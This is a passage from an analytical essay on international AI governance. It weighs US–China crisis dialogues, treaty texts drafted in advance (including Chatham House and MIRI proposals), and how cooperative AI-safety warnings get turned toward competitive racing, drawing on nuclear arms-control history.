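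Until someone runs such a test, the prudent course is to give officials both kinds of information together, along with an estimate of how China would see the same event. Trying to encourage talks by leaving out China's capabilities would probably backfire once officials learned about them from someone else.

### Briefing both sides alike

A government that understands the dangers of racing may still race if it doubts that its rival understands them. Suppose the government's payoff is 4 if both sides slow down, 3 if it races while its rival slows down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. It does better by slowing down only if the chance that its rival will too is above 50%. Even if two such governments have secretly received identical warnings, both will race if each sees only a 40% chance that the other will slow down.

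A RAND model of AI races suggests that incentives will favour faster development until the two sides coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge means that both sides know the risks, know that the other side knows them, and so on. Briefing officials in Washington and Beijing separately can't achieve this.

Wasil and colleagues recommend "track II" dialogues, meetings of experts who don't officially represent their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together leading scientists from China and the West. At their meeting in Venice in September 2024, participants called on states to agree on emergency preparations for advanced AI. Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS have discussed military AI in a separate dialogue since 2019. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions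 to use nuclear weapons. That subject is close to the Brookings-Tsinghua agenda, but the dialogue's influence on the agreement is hard to establish.

Nuclear arms control offers a better-documented precedent. At a Pugwash conference of scientists from both blocs in January 1964, two Americans argued that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, and three years later Kosygin, the Soviet premier, angrily rejected the same argument from McNamara. But in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit such defences. Soviet scientists who had come to accept the argument probably helped, but the high cost of the defences and the prospect of a large American system also gave the Soviet government reasons to agree.

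Eight years is far too long for a policy window that lasts a few months, so the meetings have to take place before the window opens. They also tend to attract people who already want cooperation and who may have little influence on the officials who will decide. Either government could use the meetings to gather intelligence. But retired officials and academics who know each other can stay in touch through a change of government, and their meetings may continue when official ones stop.

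Such a dialogue could run the Chengdu hospital case as a joint exercise, with Chinese experts playing the American government and Americans playing the Chinese one. Neither side would need to reveal secret models or real response plans. Each group could then tell the other what its own government would have done differently. The Chinese experts could say, for example, whether Beijing would ask Washington about the source of the attack before choosing a response.

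## Treaty texts and policy proposals drafted in advance

Joint crisis exercises between American and Chinese experts would not give their governments an agreement to sign when a real crisis came, so many people who want international rules on AI want to draft them now. They start from Kingdon's observation that policy windows soon close. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so a text started after a shock is likely to come too late. Officials under pressure also have little time to invent options and tend to choose among existing ones. If all this is right, people with a text ready will have more influence.

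Nothing in this argument favours treaties over other texts. It applies equally well to an emergency law or a war plan.

### Two conventions in five months

The nuclear accident conventions of 1986 are the best evidence for drafting early. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April, the IAEA's board took until 21 May to call for agreements on early notification and emergency assistance. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Iran and Iraq, then at war with each other, both took part. The IAEA's General Conference adopted the conventions in late September. United Nations records show that some 60 states soon signed them and that the notification convention came into force on 27 October.

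The experts could work from nonbinding guidelines on both subjects, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985. The IAEA later reprinted these beside the working drafts of the conventions, and the preamble of the assistance convention mentions the agency's work on guidelines, but neither fact shows how much the experts copied.

The conventions were also easy to accept. The notification convention requires states to warn others and to keep a contact point available at all times, but it includes no inspections or penalties. States could opt out of compulsory arbitration, and only three had to consent for the convention to take effect. The experts could not all agree on which accidents it should cover. The final text lets states choose whether to report accidents outside its main list, such as those involving nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers separately promised to report these.

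Before Chernobyl, the IAEA had also published voluntary standards for running nuclear plants safely, but a binding treaty on nuclear safety was not adopted until 1994. Prepared material was therefore not enough to produce a quick agreement. Binding rules on running their own power stations would have constrained governments much more than a promise to warn their neighbours. A duty to report AI incidents might be agreed as quickly as the notification convention was, but limits on AI training would probably take at least as long as the safety treaty.

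### The ozone negotiations

The Montreal Protocol is the other favourite example, but its negotiators had more time. In March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits on the chemicals responsible. They had discussed two rival plans for limits. The US, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict the use of the chemicals in spray cans, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. Neither side gave way, so the governments agreed to keep negotiating.

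The protocol they signed in September 1987 went further than either plan. It required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main chemicals by 1999, whatever the use. Earlier preparation helped mostly by giving governments a forum, shared science and several years' practice in arguing with each other, and less through the old drafts.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and regulators agreed the Basel III rules on bank capital in 2010, two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. When a policy window stays open this long, people have time to write a text from scratch. An early draft is most valuable when the window is short, but nobody can know in advance how long a window will last.

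### The PATRIOT Act and the invasion of Iraq

The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 fits the argument for drafting texts in advance better than the ozone case does, but it offers little encouragement to advocates of cooperation. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks. Several members of Congress later complained that they had barely had time to read it.

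Some provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act had been proposed before the September 11 attacks. In July 2000 the Clinton administration proposed explicitly extending to the internet a law that let police record which numbers a telephone calls. The same package would have made judges check the facts behind each request instead of accepting a prosecutor's certification. Congress passed neither change at the time. In 2001 it extended the law to the internet but left out the stronger check by judges. Supporters could reasonably call the extension an overdue update, but anyone who drafts a balanced package should expect officials in a hurry to take only the parts they want.

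The campaign to remove Saddam Hussein shows how a ready plan can go wrong even for its supporters. Mazarr's *The Iraq War and Agenda Setting* applies Kingdon's model to the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. In February 1998 a group that included Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz wrote to President Clinton calling for regime change. That October, Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, providing $97 million in military assistance for Iraqi opposition groups. Little happened as a result. By 2001 Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz were running the Defense Department, but the new administration's discussions of Iraq also made little progress until September.

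Within days of the 11 September attacks, Wolfowitz argued for action against Iraq, although there was no good evidence of Iraqi involvement. On 13 September another senior defence official gave Army planners 72 hours to work out how to seize Iraq's southern oilfields, an idea from Iraqi exiles' old plans. Mazarr sees this as ordinary behaviour for people who have a solution and are waiting for a problem. He doesn't defend it, because the administration went to war without the debate such a decision needed, and the war's advocates believed they had already thought it through.

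In the 1990s they had thought through a different plan, in which Iraqi rebels would overthrow Saddam with some American help and then run the country. Mazarr suggests that when the plan became an American invasion, they still assumed Iraqis would take care of what came next. He thinks this helps explain why they planned so poorly for the occupation.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the earlier campaign mattered. Stieb, in *The Regime Change Consensus*, traces how a coalition argued for regime change with increasing success from the Gulf War onwards. Frank Harvey calls the standard explanation, which blames the ideological agenda of Bush and his neoconservative advisers, an unsubstantiated assertion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which emphasises fear that Iraq would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass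 destruction, and a hegemony school, which emphasises the wish to preserve American dominance. If the security school is right, Bush might have chosen war even without the campaign of the 1990s.

The Iraq case also suggests that having a text is not enough to bring influence. The same people had much the same plan in 1998, and even a law in their favour, but they could do little with it until they held office and a shock had occurred. Mazarr thinks Bush might have received starkly different advice if he had made a few different appointments. Someone with a draft AI treaty therefore also needs allies in more than one government. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a forum post, suggests that an AI catastrophe on the scale of 9/11 could make responses that now seem extreme politically possible, and some of those would be directed against a rival.

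### Chatham House's off-the-shelf treaties

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, makes the fullest recent case for drafting proposals before an AI crisis. It argues that binding global rules on many aspects of AI are close to impossible today and that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. It examines three earlier crises, including WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals.

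| Crisis | What followed | How Wilkinson and colleagues explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules | All major economies suffered at once, experts understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Better British cyber defences, but little new international governance | Technical experts could coordinate informally, but no international institution had jurisdiction |
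| COVID-19 | Little lasting international machinery | Governments disputed the origin, blamed each other and competed for vaccines, and the WHO could not enforce anything |

These cases support building institutions more than drafting treaties, because a finished treaty text was not decisive in any of them. The paper's main example of a text drafted in advance is the Montreal Protocol's amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led draft existed years before governments agreed the amendment in Kigali in 2016, but no crisis prompted the agreement. The draft was available when political interests aligned, which took years of ordinary diplomacy. Chernobyl would have been a better case study, but the paper mentions it only briefly.

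Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle an agreement's scope, purpose, key obligations, wording and general approach to compliance before a crisis. The components should be modular, so that negotiators can choose the ones that suit the crisis. Existing bodies should do as much of the enforcement as possible. Harder questions about enforcement, sharing the burden and limits on sovereignty could wait until states formally approved the text.

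Drafting treaty texts in advance requires states to agree on key obligations before a crisis, although the paper assumes that they can hardly agree on anything binding. A draft commits nobody, though, so diplomats can plausibly discuss it more freely, as they did in informal talks before the Kigali Amendment. But the questions left for later are often the ones that prevent agreement, as disagreement over inspections prevented a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1963. If a draft postpones such questions, negotiators will have to settle the hardest issues during the crisis, when they have the least time.

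Some of the paper's smaller proposals avoid this problem. For instance, the Financial Stability Board already has procedures for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to financial shocks caused by AI without waiting for a new treaty.

The paper treats rivalry mainly as a reason why crises fail to produce agreements. It expects durable agreements when a crisis harms all the major powers equally, because unequal harm lets governments shift blame or claim a strategic advantage. It doesn't analyze a crisis that makes the US and China race harder, or what the draft treaties would be worth then. The proposed rapid-response teams, drawn from allied countries' AI institutes, could still operate during a race, but joint attribution, in which allies publicly name the culprit together, might intensify it. The paper cites a British and European accusation against Russia as a model of how to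 show a united front.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 leaves fewer questions open. Scher and colleagues wrote out a full agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. The US and China would lead it through an executive council, and would try to bring in every other country. The main obligations would be:

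- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be free.
- **Chips.** States would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
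- **Research.** States would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- **Other countries.** Members would use export controls, sanctions and other pressure against states that stayed out, and would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence if necessary.

The draft's limit on training is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

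For governments to use this text, leaders in both Washington and Beijing would have to fear superintelligence more than they feared each other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. The Hugging Face attack didn't create it, since the two governments agreed only to alert each other. Dangerous AI would also have to keep needing large numbers of chips, governments would have to find nearly all of those chips, and other countries would have to join or give in to pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

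The draft will also become outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. At a realistic 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100 chips would need about four years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so leaving them unmonitored seems safe. But if the computing required fell by two-thirds every year, an illustrative rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. The same chips could then produce in 54 days a model that would originally have taken them four years. To remain as strict as it was at first, the draft would have to lower its upper limit to about 4 × 10²² operations. The ban on research would slow this process, but only after the agreement came into force.

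Scher and colleagues anticipate some of this, and the parties could change the thresholds during or after negotiations. But hurried negotiators might copy the old numbers, much as the planners of the Iraq war kept an old assumption about who would govern the country.

### Keeping a draft usable

A text drafted in advance is very useful if talks begin but of little use if governments only race, since it then mostly goes unused and becomes outdated. Governments could use a few parts at home, such as the definitions or the rules for reporting incidents, but they could usually write those themselves. A text's usefulness therefore depends more on what governments do than a crisis channel's does, although a text is much cheaper.

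Modular drafting would make it more likely that some part fits the crisis. After an accident, negotiators could adopt the rules on notification and leave the limits on training for later. But they might also adopt one part without the other part that made it acceptable, as Congress did with the surveillance law. Drafters can reduce this risk by putting obligations that depend on each other in the same module. For example, a module on chip tracking could require both sides to accept it, though such a module would be harder to adopt quickly.

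Regular revision is the best way to keep drafts up to date, and the Montreal Protocol is a good model. It requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years. A large enough majority can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without new ratification. In 1990 the parties used this procedure to replace the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. Four years would be too long for AI, where a draft might need its numbers updated every six months.

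Whether each revision is worthwhile depends on the chance of talks. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an up-to-date text would be worth 10 in talks, that two years of neglect have reduced this to 5, and that the work of revising it is valued at 0.5. Revising is then worthwhile if the chance of talks before the next revision is above 10%. Numbers such as training limits could go in an annex, so that a few engineers could update them without reopening the rest of the text.

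Chinese officials may distrust a treaty written entirely by Americans, however fair it is, and would then have to spend part of a short policy window checking it for traps. The unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts could instead produce a joint draft, with disputed clauses in brackets and each side's reasons beside them. Negotiators would then know from the first day where the two sides disagreed.

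The alert channel for AI incidents is a good place to start, because the two governments have already agreed to it but left the details open. A two-page annex could specify which offices answer, what a first notice should contain and which events require one. The Vienna experts produced something similar for nuclear accidents in under four weeks, and this annex would need the consent of only two states.

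## How cooperative proposals are turned to competitive ends

Competitive capture is the use of a cooperative warning, proposal or tool to gain an advantage over a rival. For example, officials who receive a draft treaty or a warning about AI may use it this way. Three other things can happen to such a proposal that look similar but are different from capture.

Suppose the US and China are discussing a plan to license large AI training runs. If American negotiators get each country's stock of chips frozen at its present size, knowing that the US has far more, that is competitive capture. If a leading AI company persuades the regulator to set conditions that only it can meet, it gains at the expense of smaller firms and the public. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it need not involve a rival state. If the president declares unlicensed training a threat to the nation's survival and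 bypasses Congress to stop it, that is securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*, use the term for cases where someone presents an issue as an existential threat and an audience therefore accepts exceptional measures. If both governments want the licences but can't agree on inspections, cooperation has failed despite good faith on both sides. The talks on underground nuclear tests arguably failed this way in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the US wanted seven.

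Securitisation often helps a government to race, but not always. The PATRIOT Act was a clear case of securitisation with no rival state to outdo, and leaders could also justify a treaty by calling AI a threat to every country. Capture can happen in private negotiations without any talk of emergency. The hardest distinction is between capture and honest failure, because it depends on what officials privately wanted, and the documents that would show this often stay secret for decades.

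### A warning becomes a reason to get there first

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up with the US in atomic weapons within four years, and that excessive secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. They suggested sharing scientific information and international inspections. In January 1946 Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, told Congress that he saw only two alternatives, an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the US and its allies. If such weapons were going to exist, he wrote, America had to have "the best, the biggest and the most". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, quote him as an example of the realists of the time.

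A warning against racing to build a technology contains two claims, that the technology is extremely powerful and that competition between countries to build it will endanger everyone. A listener who doubts that a rival country will hold back can accept the first claim and conclude that being second would be worse than racing.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The weapon would be much more powerful than the atomic bomb, and most of the committee thought it might become a weapon of genocide. On 31 January 1950 President Truman discussed the matter with three advisers for about seven minutes. By one official's account, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said the US had no choice. The US tested a hydrogen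 bomb in 1952.

The scientists' warning probably didn't make Truman race, though. Other scientists and several officials were already campaigning for the bomb, and the Soviet test would have alarmed him anyway. Groves had wanted American supremacy before anyone asked him about international control. The record is fairly good evidence that people use warnings to justify racing, but much weaker evidence that the warnings cause it.

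### An offer made in the hope of a refusal

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 started as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a proposal that its drafters believed in. Consultants including Oppenheimer had written it for the State Department that March. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain much if the system collapsed. The US would give up its bombs in stages.

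Bernard Baruch, the financier whom the Truman administration chose to present the plan at the United Nations, changed it considerably. Rydell recounts in *Going for Baruch* that Baruch insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this staging a "hidden U.S. veto". The US would give up little early on and could abandon the process halfway without losing much, but by then the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets.

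The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months, though only the US had any, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December the UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council.

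Historians disagree about whether the Americans meant the plan seriously. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that it "was never meant to be a serious proposal" (quoted in Bischof 2010, *The Nuclear Age*, a review of their book). A study issued by the U.S. Congress in 1972 calls it "an early, serious attempt". OSTI, an office of the U.S. Energy Department, takes no side in its history but notes that American officials never considered concessions on the overall proposal.

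Zaidi and Dafoe's account helps explain how both views could be partly right. The US government included people who sincerely wanted international control, people who wanted to satisfy a frightened public, and people who expected the talks to fail and hoped to blame the Soviet Union. Baruch and his team thought they had offered as much as was safe, and they expected the US to stay ahead for decades without a deal. They therefore had little reason to bargain, whether or not they intended their proposal to be rejected.

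A more generous plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. He and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, edited the Soviet proposals with some care, but according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, this doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. By the second half of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

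### Terms that favour one side

Governments can also compete through the terms of the agreements they reach. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that people pursue through arms control. Disarmers want fewer weapons and less influence for the people who make them. Others want stability, so they try to limit the weapons that reward striking first. A third group wants an advantage, so it seeks limits that restrict the other side more than its own.

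His main case is the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, one of the SALT agreements. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a missile defence far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. They wanted 12 sites. But in August 1969 the Senate approved money for the first phase only on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, and Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for more than two sites soon. They then began to support a strict limit because it would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress allowed the US.

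In April 1970 the US proposed one or two sites for each country, and the Soviet negotiators accepted at once. After a Senate debate that summer, it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites after all if they protected only American missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Defense Department began demanding four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers, and the treaty allowed each country two sites.

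Laird's side got some of what it wanted. The treaty allowed research on more advanced defences and let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The US announced its withdrawal under that clause in 2001. Kissinger himself had told Nixon in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

*Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter about the American negotiator Paul Nitze, gives a different account of the president's motives, in which Nixon and Kissinger want a deal before the 1972 election and care little about its details. This doesn't contradict Maurer's best evidence, which concerns Laird and Packard. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, blames the wider SALT agreement for spurring the arms race it was supposed to slow, mainly because it left out missiles with several warheads.

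But the 1972 treaty also limited missile defences on both sides for almost thirty years, as officials who wanted stability had hoped. Maurer suggests that the two groups could support the same text because one valued its immediate limits and the other the options it left open for later. A treaty can also give each side an advantage. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the US obtained a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleships, and Japan obtained an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. If negotiators removed every term that gave someone an edge, some treaties would never win enough support to pass.

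### Support at home in exchange for new arms

A leader who has agreed on limits with a rival still has to get them past opponents at home, and often pays them in weapons. In the summer of 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and senators would listen to the military chiefs. The chiefs named four safeguards as conditions of their support:

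- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the treaty broke down
- better means of detecting Soviet violations

Kennedy promised all four, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The US carried out well over half of its nuclear tests after the ban, all underground.

The treaty is not to blame for all those tests. The US had exploded almost a hundred devices in 1962 alone, and without a ban many of the later tests would have spread radioactive fallout. The fourth safeguard also paid for satellites and seismic stations that made later agreements easier to verify. Kennedy's bargain looks good overall, but mainly because he got the treaty in return for the safeguards. In 1995 President Clinton offered similar safeguards, including an expensive programme to maintain warheads without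 exploding them, to win support for a ban on all nuclear tests. The Senate rejected the ban four years later, but the programme continued.

### Inspectors as cover for spies

After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons. It had little equipment or intelligence of its own and relied on governments for both. Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence services had infiltrated agents and eavesdropping equipment into the UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The technicians who installed the equipment had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the purpose was to gather information unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate.

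The evidence is unusually good for a case of this kind because Gellman relied on US government employees and documents. But a second operation makes it harder to separate inspection from spying. UNSCOM did some eavesdropping itself to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. TIME reported that UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter got radio scanners from Israeli intelligence, and that inspectors at first carried them around Iraq in backpacks. They were listening to Iraqi security units, some of which also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information that helped the inspectors would have been just as useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

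When the first reports of U.S. spying appeared in January 1999, UN officials feared they would also harm other disarmament work, according to *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999). Inspections had already stopped in December 1998, when the teams left Iraq after months of Iraqi obstruction, just before American and British bombing. The scandal helped end UNSCOM. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new body whose staff would work for the UN instead of being on loan from governments, but Iraq admitted no inspectors until November 2002.

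### The zero option

Sometimes a government makes an offer for competitive reasons and the rival later accepts it. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach any city in western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles there from 1983, and to negotiate in the meantime. Large protests followed. On 18 November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union gave up all of its own. A diplomat quoted in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) said people saw this "zero option" as "impossible and ridiculous". The Soviet Union would have scrapped about 1,100 missiles in return for the US cancelling missiles it had not yet deployed.

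The idea came from Europe, but Richard Perle, a defence official who had fought hard against SALT, championed it in Washington. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected that the offer wasn't negotiable and would look like a cover for an arms build-up. According to the History News Network, Perle recalled that his superior, Caspar Weinberger, hesitated because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that one official later said the aim had been to make sure the talks failed, while others denied this. Reagan himself seems to have wanted the deal. Kieninger writes that he saw the removal of all the missiles as the ideal outcome.

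To illustrate Weinberger's fear, suppose that a cynical government values a refusal at 2, for the propaganda, and an acceptance at −3, because it would lose weapons it wants. It expects to gain from making the offer if it thinks the chance of acceptance is below 40%. A sincere government that values an agreement at 6 would make the same offer whatever the chance. The rival therefore can't tell from the offer alone whether the government is sincere, and a cynical government that misjudges the chance may have to honor an agreement it didn't want.

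For several years the cynics seemed to be right. In July 1982 Nitze and his Soviet counterpart worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. American missiles began to arrive in Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. But in December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all such missiles and shorter-range ones. Brookings (2016) puts the total destroyed by 1991 at 2,692.

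One change was that by 1987 the US had deployed missiles in Europe that it could trade away, some of which could hit Soviet targets within minutes, so zero was no longer a one-sided bargain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* credits the deployment and says that the Soviets "folded". The timing only partly fits this explanation. The Soviets first responded to the missiles by leaving the talks. They returned early in 1985, but there was no treaty until Gorbachev, who took power that March, had changed several Soviet positions.

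Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military and improve relations with the West. He first insisted that any deal on these missiles depend on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme, then dropped this condition in February 1987. Verification had also seemed an insurmountable obstacle, but when the US proposed inspections at "any time and place" in March, the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the Soviets were even willing to go further than the US. Deployment had produced a stalemate before Gorbachev, but it gave him more to gain from a deal. One case can't show how much deployment and Gorbachev each contributed.

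The form of the offer also helped. Zero missiles was a simple, public demand that treated both sides equally once the American missiles existed, so it would have been embarrassing for Reagan to refuse when Gorbachev agreed. Baruch's plan, by contrast, would have required Stalin to reveal his secrets first and trust the US to disarm later. Perle ended up improving the treaty. He told WGBH that the US had made a mistake in agreeing at the 1986 Reykjavik summit to let the Soviet Union keep some missiles in Asia, and had then successfully pressed it to give them up.

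Such a reversal is probably unusual. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, but they still exist. According to the National Security Archive, the plan's drafters thought there was almost no chance the United States would accept it and hoped for propaganda gains.

### How strong is the evidence from AI policy?

The clearest AI case is the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up to study the risks of advanced AI and test for them. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI tasks that include assessing "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology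 by foreign governments, and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) sees a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and competitiveness.

The department announced its competitive purpose. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well be correct, and accurate findings can serve a competitive purpose as easily as biased ones.

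But CAISI also kept much of the institute's work. It still makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a continuing emphasis on testing and guidance. The institute had also never been a neutral international body. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which made it the industry's main point of contact for safety testing, also called for American leadership in AI. Even without the institute, the Trump administration could have created an office to assess Chinese models. Capture seems a fair description of what happened to the institute's name and international role, but an exaggeration of what happened to its testing.

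People have clearly argued for a national AI project, but the evidence that their arguments have affected policy is weak. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it would be extremely dangerous, and that the US government would and should take charge of building it before China did. Here a warning about AI clearly becomes a reason to build it first. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to human-level AI. This is a less clear example, because the recommendation doesn't mention the danger of losing control of AI. Companies still lead AI development in the US, so any influence on policy has fallen well short of a national project.

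Appeals to China's progress are common, and many aren't competitive capture. When an American company says that a safety rule would help China, it may just want to avoid the rule, in which case the claim is ordinary lobbying or an attempt at regulatory capture. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued, among other things, that a patchwork of rules would slow America in its competition with China. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Senators had other reasons to oppose the ban, including their states' rights, but the vote shows that invoking China isn't always enough to win an argument.

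David Sacks came closer to capture when he treated the Hugging Face attack, an AI accident, as a reason to loosen limits on American models. But he already favoured lighter regulation, and as with Groves, the shock seems to have given him a new argument for it.

### Writers who think competing is safer

The word "capture" implies that someone has misused a proposal, which some writers would dispute. Maurer explains the theory behind seeking advantage through arms control. If some states are more likely than others to start wars, because of their ideology, their institutions or their status as rising powers, then peace depends on the more peaceful states staying stronger. In this theory, a treaty that restrains the dangerous state and favours the peaceful one would serve the purpose of arms control. Maurer says it is tempting but wrong to dismiss this as a cynical ploy, though he adds that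 scholars disagree about which states are dangerous.

Aschenbrenner applies similar reasoning to AI. He thinks authoritarian control of superintelligence would be a catastrophe, and that the most dangerous race is a close one, in which neither side dares to slow down. A country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. It could also offer its rivals a share of the benefits if they agreed not to compete, and they would have good reason to accept. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a related proposal, that a coalition of democracies gain a decisive lead and then use both threats and offers to bring other countries in. Two years later Amodei was calling for coordination on the pace of AI itself, so at least one advocate of a democratic lead has come to think that a lead isn't enough.

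The argument has force, because a government that is far behind has little to offer in talks, and the zero option succeeded only after the US had deployed its missiles. But Chinese leaders who believed that their own country was the responsible one would find it just as persuasive, and both countries would then be running the close race that Aschenbrenner fears. A lead also makes a country safer only if its leaders know roughly how long it will last and use some of it to be cautious. From November 1945 onwards, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, and Truman believed him, but it took less than four.

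## Whether the risk of capture is a reason not to prepare

If competitors can turn warnings and proposals to their own use, advocates of cooperation could stop supplying them. They would publish no draft treaties before a shock, prepare no statements about how dangerous AI has become, and say little when an incident occurs. The argument for holding back in this way has three premises:

1. Competitors will take whatever serves them from a warning or proposal and ignore the rest.
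2. A prepared warning gives them alarm or legitimacy that they would otherwise lack.
3. The added harm, meaning harm beyond what would have happened without the warning, is greater than the gain if talks open.

The first premise is often true, as when Congress extended internet surveillance in 2001 but left out the stronger check by judges. On its own, though, it is weak support for holding back, because a competitor does no added harm by adopting an argument if it would have acted the same way without it. The case for holding back therefore depends on the other two premises.

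### Would governments race without the warnings?

The main reply to the second premise is that states may race anyway, since plenty of people promote an AI race without any help from safety advocates. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that some sincerely believe in it, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, describes industry and national security officials citing the race to resist competition and privacy rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same language in what the major AI companies told the Trump administration as it prepared its AI Action Plan.

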